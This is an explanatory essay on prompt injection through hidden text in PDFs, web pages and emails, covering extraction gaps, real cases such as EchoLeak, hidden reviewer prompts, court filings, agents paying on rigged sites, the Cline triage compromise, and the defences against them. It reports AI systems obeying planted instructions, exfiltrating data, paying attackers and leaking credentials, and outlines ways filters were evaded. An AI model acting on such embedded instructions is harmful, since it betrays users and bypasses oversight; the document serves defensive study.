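Liu and Ming conclude that exposure depends mainly on the software that prepares the document and less on the model that reads it. The best evidence comes from changing the software while keeping the model the same, as the table does by comparing the same models through the API (the interface for programmers) and through the company's web chat.

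| Model | Gaps exposed through the API | Gaps exposed through web chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

(The seventh service, Qwen, used different models for the two routes.) Neither route was consistently safer, so a company that has tested a model through one can't assume the result holds for the other. The hosting company can also matter. Liu and Ming found 17 gaps with GPT-5.4 when they reached it through Microsoft's Azure instead of OpenAI's own API.

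They also changed the model while keeping the company's API the same. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ considerably in ability, yet all three exposed the same 15 gaps. If better reading or greater caution decided the outcome, the strongest model should have done better than the weakest. OpenAI's results varied slightly, from 21 gaps with GPT-5.4 to 18 with GPT-5.5. The three gaps that disappeared all involved text hidden by its size or position. The same three were missing on Azure, which suggests a change in how the software handles such text.

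Gemini's web chat exposed nothing on short documents, probably because Google's software turned each page into a picture for the model to read, and the picture doesn't include text that is invisible on the page. Liu and Ming then put the altered page at the end of longer files. Gemini still exposed nothing at 40 and 80 pages, but the count jumped to 21 at 120 pages, with no notice to the user that the processing had changed. They suspect that Google wanted to save money, which is plausible because Li estimates that extracting text costs about a hundredth as much as having a model read pictures of the pages.

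A picture may help less when the model also receives the extracted text. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's API sends models from GPT-4o onwards both the text and an image of each page, and Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same arrangement for Claude. If the services already worked this way in March 2026, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 received both versions and still repeated the wrong one through 21 and 15 gaps respectively. GPT-5.4 may have done so partly because OpenAI's API gives models before GPT-5.6 a low-detail image by default. But a model that compared the text and image carefully might have caught some of the differences, so the software is not responsible for the whole result. For Word and PowerPoint files, OpenAI's API supplies only text, so the model has no image to compare it with.

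Li's experiments on Office files, which used newer products, also show that the software has a large effect. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 identical extracted text from four altered documents. All three answered wrongly every time, but correctly when the text came from clean documents. Opus 5.5 checked the inflated spreadsheet total against the individual items, and they matched because the extractor had inflated the items too. The prompt restricted the models to the extracted text, so they couldn't discover the error. The experiment shows that the text caused the mistake, but not that a model with access to the file would have made it.

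In October 2026 Li tested eight finished products with five altered documents, making ten attempts with each document. At least one document misled each product, and the attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 attempts. Products from the same company differed widely. Claude's chat assistant repeated the altered version in 80% of attempts and the coding agent Claude Code in 24%. Google's Gemini did so in 100% of attempts and its coding agent, Antigravity, in 22%. Claude Code and Antigravity often unpacked the file and examined its parts, whereas chat assistants apparently received text that software had already extracted.

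When an agent chooses how to open a file, the result depends on the model as well as the software. Li tested Notion, an application for notes and documents that lets the user select the model. Notion gave the altered version in every attempt with Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro selected, but never with Grok 4.6, because Grok also had a vision-language model look at the rendered document. Li correctly attributes the difference to how the document reached the model, but the application and files were the same, and Grok took the extra step.

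Liu and Ming's conclusion holds up well for services that prepare files in a fixed way, but a more careful model can make a large difference when it decides how to inspect a document.

### Text that arrives and text that a model obeys

Liu and Ming planted only harmless claims and short answers. Their results measure exposure, meaning that content from the unseen version reached the model and the model repeated it as if it belonged to the document. They did not test whether a model would carry out a command that arrived the same way, which they say explicitly is a separate question. GPT-5.4's 21 gaps are therefore routes for false content, but they don't show that it would have obeyed an attacker's commands.

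Two small tests from the autumn of 2026 suggest that models often notice commands in text people can't see and decline to follow them. In Saxton's test, four of the instructions reached the model by three routes, including a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. When asked about the bins, the system gave the correct price and collection days each time. It also listed the four instructions as untrusted text. Saxton checked afterwards for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

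In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) had Claude and Codex prepare answer sheets for two versions of an algebra quiz. Both versions looked the same when printed, with five questions and an optional challenge, but one also contained text that didn't print: a sixth question, a request that the AI identify itself, and a phrase from *The Shining* for it to repeat. Both assistants solved the sixth question, but neither identified itself or repeated the phrase. With the ordinary version, neither assistant added a sixth question.

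Both assistants mentioned that the sixth question was not on the printed page, and Claude explained that it had included the question for completeness. Howard still sees a problem, because text that no student could see had changed the assistants' work. Li's scoring counts an attack as successful only if the model adopts the altered version without pointing out the discrepancy, so neither answer sheet would count. The more sensible view depends on who receives the answers. A teacher who reads the note can delete the extra solution, but a program that passes the answers on automatically may drop the note.

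These tests are too small to give a rate. Howard ran each version once per assistant, and Saxton describes one page and one question. The instructions were also fairly easy to recognise, because a request for somebody's configuration files is out of place on a page about bin collections.

A false claim is harder for a model to recognise than a hidden instruction. One of Saxton's instructions was to tell the user that the £52 subscription was free, but the model gave the correct price. If the hidden text had listed a price of £0 instead, the model would have had two prices and no command to distrust. A payment term of 14 days in a contract looks just as ordinary, and in Liu and Ming's tests models usually accepted such text as part of the document.

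## Where have disguised instructions turned up in practice?

Researchers testing a disguised instruction choose the file, the model and the question, but in real use the instruction works only if it reaches a model that somebody relies on, gets past any checks, and calls for something the model can do. Public reports often establish only that the text was there. Some describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated, others describe attempts found in real use, and others describe confirmed harm.

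### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and files. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved that email along with internal material. Instructions in the email then made Copilot put some of the material into a web address, which the employee's browser contacted without the employee having to click on anything.

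Copilot had a filter for injected instructions. Aim got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the email's recipient, which disguised them as ordinary correspondence rather than a system message.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Copilot followed the disguised instructions only in Aim's demonstration, and Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

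Some demonstrations don't involve a product. Forcepoint, another security company, tested hidden instructions on an email summariser it had built, using synthetic data in an isolated lab. Such a test can show that a design is weak, but not that any company's mail was at risk.

### Research papers with messages for reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions, such as to give a positive review, were in white or tiny type. A professor at Waseda University defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who let AI do their work, but this defence would be more convincing if the instructions had been to include a telltale word rather than to praise the paper.

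The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded the same month. It said hidden text meant to win a favourable review was scientific misconduct, even though its rules barred reviewers from using language models. It compared the practice to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't supposed to take it.

Nikkei's count of attempts doesn't show whether any model followed the hidden instructions. Janis Keuper measured the possible effect later that year in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, using 1,000 model-written reviews of papers from an earlier conference. Simple injections raised the share of favourable verdicts to as much as 100%. But many of the models already recommended more than 95% of papers without any injection, so for those models the hidden text could have raised the share by less than five percentage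 points.

In 2026 ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, asking any language model that read them to include certain phrases in the review. The phrases appeared in reviews by several hundred people who had agreed not to use language models, and ICML rejected nearly 500 papers that these reviewers had submitted.

This is good evidence that models in everyday use follow hidden text in a PDF. It doesn't show how often they do, because the conference couldn't know how many reviewers used a model that ignored the instruction. Adding an odd phrase is also a smaller request than changing a verdict. The result still contrasts with Howard's algebra quiz, where both assistants declined to repeat a planted phrase.

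### Court filings

*The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*, by a lawyer at Harris Beach Murtha, concerns a Connecticut man who was suing a medical group without a lawyer. In July 2026, Judge Walter Spader was reading the case file on paper when he noticed odd white space in two of the man's filings. The space contained instructions, in tiny white text, for any AI that read the document to agree with the plaintiff and help reverse a clerk's earlier decision against him.

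*Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the judge's decision of 6 August, which says that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text "had no impact on a ruling". *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) slightly overstates this by reporting that the court does not use AI to process documents in any way. The judge had used Google's Gemini to translate a foreign decision and an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities.

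The defence was a possible reader as well as the court. Harris Beach Murtha point out that opposing lawyers now routinely put incoming documents through AI. Nobody has reported whether the defence did so here, or how its software responded to the text.

The plaintiff said he had been auditing the court's AI. He told Koebler that either the court used no AI and the text would do nothing, or an AI system would come across it and reveal that the court used one. He left out a third possibility, that the instruction would work unnoticed and a judge would read a slanted summary. The judge didn't believe him. The plaintiff could have raised his concern in visible text, and he had kept hiding messages, mostly jokes, after the court warned him.

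Connecticut's recently adopted court rule on AI covered unreliable output, such as invented cases, but not tampered input, so the judge relied on the court's general authority over its own proceedings. He let the case continue but took away the plaintiff's right to file electronically, a fitting penalty because white text is lost when printed on white paper.

The foreign decision came from a Brazilian labour court, which had fined two lawyers for hidden text earlier in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the court's own AI tool flagged the text, and the fine was about $16,000. The court treated the text as an attempt to manipulate that tool. But the text asked the AI to contest the claim only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. Contesting a claim is the job of the defendant's lawyers,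 so the wording better fits an attempt to manipulate an AI tool they might use.

Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions tests by lawyers in which some models quickly pointed out hidden text and others didn't, so users can't assume that their own tool will catch it.

### Web pages aimed at agents that can pay

By early July 2026 the security company Zscaler had found live websites that tried to get money out of AI agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site posing as documentation for programming software. Text hidden from visitors told agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The site repeated the demand in its structured metadata, the labelled fields that describe a page to search engines. Zscaler suggests that agents may trust these fields more than ordinary page text, which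 would make this a disguise by form, but it didn't test this. The same attacker had ten software repositories linking to similar sites.

Zscaler then gave 26 models a browser and a simulated payment method, and sent them to the site. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler set no spending limit because it wanted to measure the greatest possible exposure.

Some of the four models might have paid because the visible page said the software cost $3, rather than because of the hidden text. Human visitors saw the same request for payment, and Zscaler reports no comparison with a version of the page without the hidden text. It also doesn't say how many times it ran each model.

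Another site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to treat it as the official address. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they were also given the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another. Access to the real site seems to have mattered more than any general tendency to distrust the fake.

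Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact". The websites were real, but the payments took place in a sandbox with no money in it. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received funds, though in larger amounts than the site asked for. Zscaler thinks the funds may have come from earlier attacks. The report doesn't identify anyone whose agent paid.

An OECD database of AI incidents nevertheless lists the case as having caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't support that claim, and the summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) is marked as AI-generated. Anyone using the database to count cases of confirmed harm would wrongly include this one.

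### Emails written for a person and a machine

Fraudulent emails have the most varied hidden text, partly because two kinds of software may read them. A security scanner decides whether to deliver the message, and an assistant may later summarise it or act on it.

Some hidden text targets AI-based email scanners. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text instructing a language model to classify the email as benign. The security company StrongestLayer reported the email.

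A 2026 phishing campaign came closer to imitating system configuration. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes real emails containing text laid out like web browser data, as if the software around the model had supplied a list of the user's open tabs. Part of the text was in the first person, like an assistant's own thoughts. This kind of imitation had raised attack success in the role confusion experiments. Scholten and Filar work for Sublime Security, which sells email protection. They report that its scanner flagged the messages, but not whether the text fooled other companies' scanners.

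They are confident that the text was an attack on scanners, though they acknowledge that the imitation data could also have been used to track the emails. Somebody who drafted the email with a browser assistant could instead have pasted in part of the assistant's own prompt by accident. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* quotes a researcher with similar doubts about another phishing email. Its hidden text contained instructions for AI systems to reason at great length, which might have overwhelmed an automated check, but the researcher couldn't rule out that it was noise or a false flag.

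On 7 October 2026, Barracuda, another seller of email security, reported an email campaign aimed at both people and their assistants. The emails carried a password-protected attachment, which ordinary scanners can't open, and hidden text that could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent if the person overlooked it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, notes that Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Barracuda was also describing what the hidden text could do, not recording a case in which an assistant did it. Over a year earlier, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had reported malicious prompts hidden inside benign-looking emails.

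Another of Barracuda's examples closely fits the small company with the invoice assistant. An invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the AI summarising it to add a priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary would then send the next payment to the attacker.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a similar invoice fraud, which Sublime reported on 26 October. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and appeared to come from the head of their company. Each enclosed a bill for around $88,000 from a cybersecurity firm, with a 10% discount about to expire. The emails also contained hidden instructions for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its PDF to an address that looked like the accounts department's.

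Forwarding an invoice to accounts is part of such an agent's normal work, so the instruction fits the task far better than a demand for passwords would. In VPI-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task much more often when it resembled the agent's assigned task.

Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. Trent's account contains no case of an agent forwarding the message, either in Sublime's tests or at a target company. Its statement that the agent "has already performed the routing" describes the attacker's intended outcome.

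### When somebody was harmed

The court, web and email cases have no confirmed victim, but an incident at Cline, which makes a coding assistant, did affect users. In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's software that also installed OpenClaw, a different AI agent, on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

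Days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described a weakness in how Cline handled bug reports. Cline used an AI system to sort the reports, and the title of each one went directly into the system's prompt. Anybody could submit a report, and Khan's demonstration used a title that looked like an error message from one of the system's tools. According to Khan, somebody else used the same weakness to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

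If that is right, a model obeyed a disguised instruction and thousands of people received software they hadn't asked for. The damage was limited mainly because the attacker chose OpenClaw, which is not itself malicious.

### How common are these attacks?

The largest reported figures mostly cover things other than disguised instructions. Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails with hidden text, a figure repeated in OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026). The hidden text was harmless filler meant to make a message look ordinary to a filter, not to instruct a model. Microsoft (2026) reported a high-volume phishing campaign in which attackers put invisible characters known from prompt injection research inside words such as "funding" so that filters wouldn't recognise the words.

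Some vendors also use "prompt injection" for the filler. Bertiger and Wescott, who also work for Sublime, used it this way in May 2026 to describe phishing emails padded with an Adidas newsletter and a passage from a romance novel. They report that this is the most common form. The kind that makes headlines, where the text contains instructions for a model to do something it shouldn't, accounted for less than 1%. They don't say exactly less than 1% of what, and the figure predates the October campaign, but it is useful because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

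The vendors' labels can also mislead because they don't always match NIST's. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" for attacks that try to make an agent act and "indirect" for those that try to change a scanner's verdict. NIST would call both indirect because a third party wrote the email. Adding up different companies' figures for "indirect prompt injection" would therefore mix different kinds of attack.

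In April 2026 Google described a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It found that malicious examples had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though that percentage alone doesn't show how many there were. Most were unsophisticated. Google also found many instructions that weren't really attacks, including jokes and attempts by site owners to improve how AI systems described them.

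Microsoft's count from February 2026 also found companies promoting themselves. Over 60 days it found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, placed behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The prompts asked for the summary but also told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were ordinary businesses, not criminal gangs. A user who clicked would probably never learn why the assistant kept recommending the company.

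Google and Microsoft also sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in their figures, but they see more than a company that sees only its own customers' mail. The OECD's database isn't an independent check, at least in these two cases, because its entries summarise the vendors' findings.

Even an impartial count depends on how an attack is defined. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins its report on injections found on the web with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. A scanner that searches for text addressed to AI would flag that page but miss an attack like EchoLeak, whose instructions never mentioned an AI.

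## Can inputs be cleaned or checked before the model reads them?

A company whose assistant reads invoices can clean each file before the model reads it, or check the file and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. Cleaning alters every file, so any damage it does affects harmless documents too. Checking leaves the files unchanged but requires someone to respond to the alarms.

### Escaping imitation markers

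The narrowest cleaning measure targets typed copies of special tokens. If the tokenizer encodes these copies as ordinary text, whoever supplied the text cannot use them to create a real message boundary. The characters stay the same and only their encoding changes, so legitimate documents, such as a programming manual that quotes a marker, keep their meaning.

The standard option for doing this misses some markers used around tool output. Zhan and colleagues report that this gap affects 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On every model they tested that has these missed markers, an imitation built only from them succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often with the genuine tokens than with ordinary text. A developer who switches the option on could therefore wrongly assume it protects tool output.

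Zhan and colleagues also tested full escaping against attackers who replaced the markers with alternatives. The table shows the attack's success rate with the best of six alternatives fixed in advance, and with the best found by searching 115 to 133 candidates.

| Model | No escaping | Escaping, six fixed alternatives | Escaping, after a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
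| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The search restored most of the attack success that escaping had removed, so the middle column alone makes escaping look like a stronger defence than it is on three of the four models. Escaping is still worth doing because it doesn't inconvenience honest users and it stops the simplest version of the attack, but it doesn't stop a model from treating an imitation as genuine. The role spoofing attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 worked without any genuine special tokens.

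### Removing what people cannot see

A second kind of cleaning removes invisible characters. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, includes a sanitiser that deletes zero-width characters and text-direction overrides. It replaces control characters with a visible symbol, so that they show up as content instead of silently affecting the model. Its documentation does not guarantee a complete defence against prompt injection.

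Removing every invisible character would not harm an English invoice, but some scripts and emoji need those characters, and a name in Hindi could come out with the wrong letter shapes. It would also erase the marks that *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* uses to detect whether a model was trained on a particular text. A narrower filter would do less damage but could miss an attack. Graves tested two families of invisible characters that can encode a message, and a filter that covers only one lets the other through.

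Web pages need a different kind of cleaning because styling and labels can hide text written in ordinary letters. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested three defences on a system that retrieves pages to answer questions, using 6,200 pages written in the style of social media. One defence cleaned the page code, another cleaned the characters, and a third required the model to cite a passage for every sentence of its answer. The table shows the attack success rate for each hiding place.

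| Where the instruction was | No measures | Page code cleaned | Characters cleaned | All three measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passage | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Description of an image | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility label | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

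Each kind of cleaning worked almost only against the disguise it targeted, and neither did much against accessibility labels. Taking the better of the two cleaning results in each row gives an average of about 10%, compared with 4.7% for all three measures together. The citation rule probably accounts for much of the difference.

On harmless pages, the two kinds of cleaning together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points and made its search ranking slightly worse. Some loss is to be expected, because image descriptions are meant for people who cannot see the picture, and a chart's description may be the only text that gives its figures.

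Of the attacks that still succeeded, 49% were visible commands, which cleaning out hidden text would not remove. The models tested were fairly old (the newest was Qwen2.5-14B), so the attacks may succeed less often on current ones.

### What false alarms cost

Because injected files are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a company receives a million files, 100 of which contain a planted instruction. A detector that catches 95% of the injected files and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 106 would be real.

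In general, if *p* is the share of files that are injected, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is this small, *f* matters much more than *d*. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five real alarms, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones. If an employee spent one minute on each alarm, reviewing the original detector's alarms would take about 168 hours. If the company rejected every flagged file automatically, thousands of honest suppliers would wait for their money.

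The figure of 100 per million is invented, but one measurement of the web found a lower rate. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, reviewed the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. At that rate, the same detector would produce about 8 real alarms and 10,000 false ones per million pages.

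The true rate on the web is probably higher, because a phrase search cannot find instructions that are worded differently. A finance department's inbox may also attract more attacks than an average web page. But phrase matching also flags a lot of harmless text. Only 43% of the search's 27,860 matches were injections. The rest included tutorials, news articles and code examples about prompt injection, all of which a simple phrase filter would have blocked.

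### Checking a PDF before extraction

Text extraction discards most of the evidence of how somebody hid a passage in a PDF, but a check on the original file can still use it.

Few products clean or check inputs well. Liu and Ming found only one publicly available PDF extractor, OpenDataLoader, that advertised filters against prompt injection. Its filters blocked 3 of the 11 kinds of hidden text in Liu and Ming's catalogue, and did not deal reliably with PDFs whose visible words come out altered or reordered when extracted. The Chinese assistant Kimi K2.6 mostly dropped whole hidden paragraphs but often let through a few hidden characters attached to a visible answer, which is enough to change a payment reference.

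Liu and Ming wrote their own scanner, which looks for structures that can make the extracted text differ from the page, regardless of the text's content. It flagged test files for all 25 gaps. The team had written each rule for a particular gap, so this tested whether the rules worked as designed. It doesn't show what share of real attacks the scanner would catch.

The false alarm figures are more informative because they come from ordinary files. In 5,000 PDFs from the web, each category of high-confidence finding appeared in at most 0.46% of files. But in 4,722 academic papers, 6.81% had a high-confidence finding about fonts. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these papers by hand and found all of them harmless. Most came from TeX, a typesetting system common in the sciences that often omits the table linking shapes to characters. A university that blocked every such file would reject many legitimate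 papers. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner only to choose files for a closer look, which is practical because the scanner takes less than 0.3 seconds per academic PDF.

A detector can also use a file's structure together with its text. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this with 29,322 generated PDFs, a third of which contain injected instructions. It pairs injected files with harmless variants of the same documents, so a detector could not score well just by recognising how the files were made.

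They compared detectors on 2,919 files kept out of training. Their main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged files that are injected) with recall (the share of injected files that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | What it used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined detector | Structure and text | 0.960 |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree model | Structure | 0.651 |
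| Logistic regression | Structure | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard, Meta's injection classifier | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| TF-IDF, a word-frequency model | Extracted text | 1.000 |

The word-frequency model's perfect score is the least trustworthy. Thienpreecha and Subramanian had wrapped every planted instruction in the same marker so that they could later check that the instruction was present. Their audit found that the model relied partly on this marker and on other artificial phrases. Real attackers would not mark their text this way. The team removed the marker from the text before giving it to the combined detector. That detector's performance also fell to chance level when they shuffled the labels and retrained it, which suggests that it had originally learned something real about the files.

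PromptGuard caught only 25% of the injected files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian take this as evidence that extraction removes useful information, but the comparison favours their own detector, because they trained it on more than 23,000 files from the same generator and used PromptGuard as released. The two structural models show that structure alone was not enough either.

The combined detector missed 2 of the 973 injected test files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 4%. Its reported accuracy on the matched pairs implies that all or nearly all of these 78 were matched variants rather than unaltered originals, and that it flagged about 8% of the variants. Its false alarm rate on real files would therefore depend heavily on how many of them resemble the variants. If the 4% rate held in the example of a million files, only about one alarm in 400 would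 be real.

All the harmless documents were synthetic and one page long, so real contracts and scanned invoices could give different results. The detector also performed poorly on some hiding methods it had not been trained on. For messages spelled out by the first letters of lines or words, it ranked the injected file above its harmless partner in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

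### Comparing the page with the text

Another check compares what a person sees with what the extractor returns, so it doesn't need a rule for each hiding method. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that searches the extracted text for passages resembling ten suspicious phrases. For each matching passage, the tool makes a picture of that part of the page and reads it with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into characters. If suspicious words are in the extracted text but not in the picture, the tool reports a hidden instruction.

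Murray ran the tool on the 3,257 papers that the machine learning conference ICML accepted in 2025. It raised three false alarms, all caused by OCR errors, two involving non-English letters and one very small print. At that rate, the company with a million files would get about 920 false alarms. The conference had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors removed them before publication or the tool missed them.

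On another set of real documents, the tool found the hidden instruction in all 113 files that had one, and flagged none of the six files where the instruction was visible. This perfect score may overstate the tool's accuracy, because Murray found many of these documents by searching the web for phrases like the ones the tool looks for. The sample is therefore less likely to include attackers who avoided familiar wording.

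The initial phrase search keeps false alarms down, but it also means the tool can only catch instructions. In the contract where the page gives 60 days for payment and the extracted text gives 14, the planted term contains no suspicious phrase, so the tool would never compare the two versions. Comparing every passage would solve this, but it would also flag a lot of honest material, such as the speaker notes in most presentations, which don't appear on the slide.

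Speed is another obstacle. Murray's tool took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, so a million papers would take one such laptop over two years. Liu and Ming suggest running a fast structural scan on every file and comparing the two versions only in flagged files, but this would miss anything the scan overlooked.

Giving the model only a picture of each page avoids the comparison. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against mismatched PDF text, provided the service does it for every page. Gemini's web chat appeared to stop doing so on long documents. Any instruction visible in the picture still reaches the model.

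### Screening text in images

When the supplier sends a photograph of the invoice, there is no extracted text to compare, but an application can transcribe the photograph with OCR and pass the result to the same classifier it uses for other text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that a detector that reads only a file's embedded text may miss instructions in the pixels, while one that reads only OCR output may miss text hidden in the file. A company that accepts PDFs containing pictures would need to check both the embedded text and the OCR output.

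The transcript can also differ from what the model reads. Colour, font and resolution affect OCR, and some images show different words at different sizes. The screening software should therefore examine the image exactly as the model will receive it, after any resizing.

Removing a suspicious instruction from a picture is also difficult. Blanking out all text would make a photographed invoice useless, and blanking out one line could remove a payment term along with the instruction. Rejecting the photograph is safer for the company but unfair to an honest supplier whose layout confused the software. *CrackedPDFs* excludes scanned documents, so its detector's high score does not measure how well image screening works.

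### Classifying the words

Text classifiers assess the meaning of text, so in principle they can catch an instruction whether it is visible, hidden or transcribed from a picture. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *Control Illusion*) compared eight defences on 13 sets of tasks. One is a specially trained model, and the others either remove suspicious text or block the whole input.

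The table gives averages over all the tasks. Usefulness is the score on the user's task with no attack, where 1 is perfect. The known tricks combine standard injection phrases, and the plain request has no disguise. In the adaptive attack, another model rewrites the planted text to get around the defence.

| Defence | Response | Usefulness | Known tricks | Plain request | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
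| None | None | 0.74 | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | Removes text | 0.74 | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| DataFilter | Removes text | 0.63 | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | Removes text | 0.74 | 58% | 50% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | Blocks input | 0.55 | 12% | 26% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | Blocks input | 0.66 | 25% | 30% | 92% |
| PIGuard | Blocks input | 0.72 | 22% | 27% | 79% |
| Attention Tracker | Blocks input | 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

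PISanitizer performed very well, but not when the attacker adapted to it. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but it also blocked so many harmless inputs that the assistant became almost useless. No defence in the table kept the assistant highly useful while holding the adaptive attack to a low success rate. These tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open model against which most attacks succeeded when it had no defence, so the percentages don't apply directly to current commercial assistants.

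Planted text was even harder to stop when it was a wrong answer instead of a command. It succeeded 81% of the time without a defence and 44% to 82% of the time with six of the seven defences in the table. Only Attention Tracker stopped it, but it also blocked every harmless input on those questions. A text classifier cannot determine which of two payment terms is true.

The supplier's line about capital letters is probably a difficult case too. Most classifiers learn from attacks, which tend to contain commands, threats or attempts to override earlier instructions, but this line has the same form as a genuine tax number.

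### Marking untrusted text

An application can instead pass the text on and mark it as untrusted. In 2024 Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed Spotlighting in *Defending against indirect prompt injection attacks with spotlighting*. One version puts a marker between the words of the untrusted text and tells the model what the marker means. This makes a fake boundary inside the passage less convincing, because the markers continue on both sides of it. The extra characters could cause mistakes in legitimate content that has to be exact, such as code or account numbers.

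Later experiments suggest that telling the model to distrust a passage may not be enough. In every test, Guo and Wei told their models not to follow instructions in the retrieved pages, yet with no other defence, attacks still succeeded 25% of the time. Their system did not use Spotlighting, so this result applies to the warning and not to the continuous marking.

A web page's code also shows whether a passage is a heading, a comment or a description, but plain text extraction removes these cues. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages in four formats. With plain text, some of the smaller models followed planted instructions in up to 8% of trials. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% for formats that kept the structure.

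That is an argument against flattening pages, but keeping all the code can also keep hidden injections. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in real use were in parts of the page or server response that a browser doesn't display. An application could remove those parts first and keep the structure of what remains. This would remove some descriptions and labels, but the model would still have cues about where each visible passage came from.

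### Reading the model's internal state

The last kind of check runs while the model processes the input. The software around the model always has a record of which messages came from a tool. If the model's hidden states indicate that it is processing part of a tool message as the user's words, the software can stop the model before it acts.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each passage. This worked until they added a line to the planted text telling the model how to answer. The share of attacks caught this way then fell from 100% to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B. Asking the question for every passage would also have taken a lot of extra computation.

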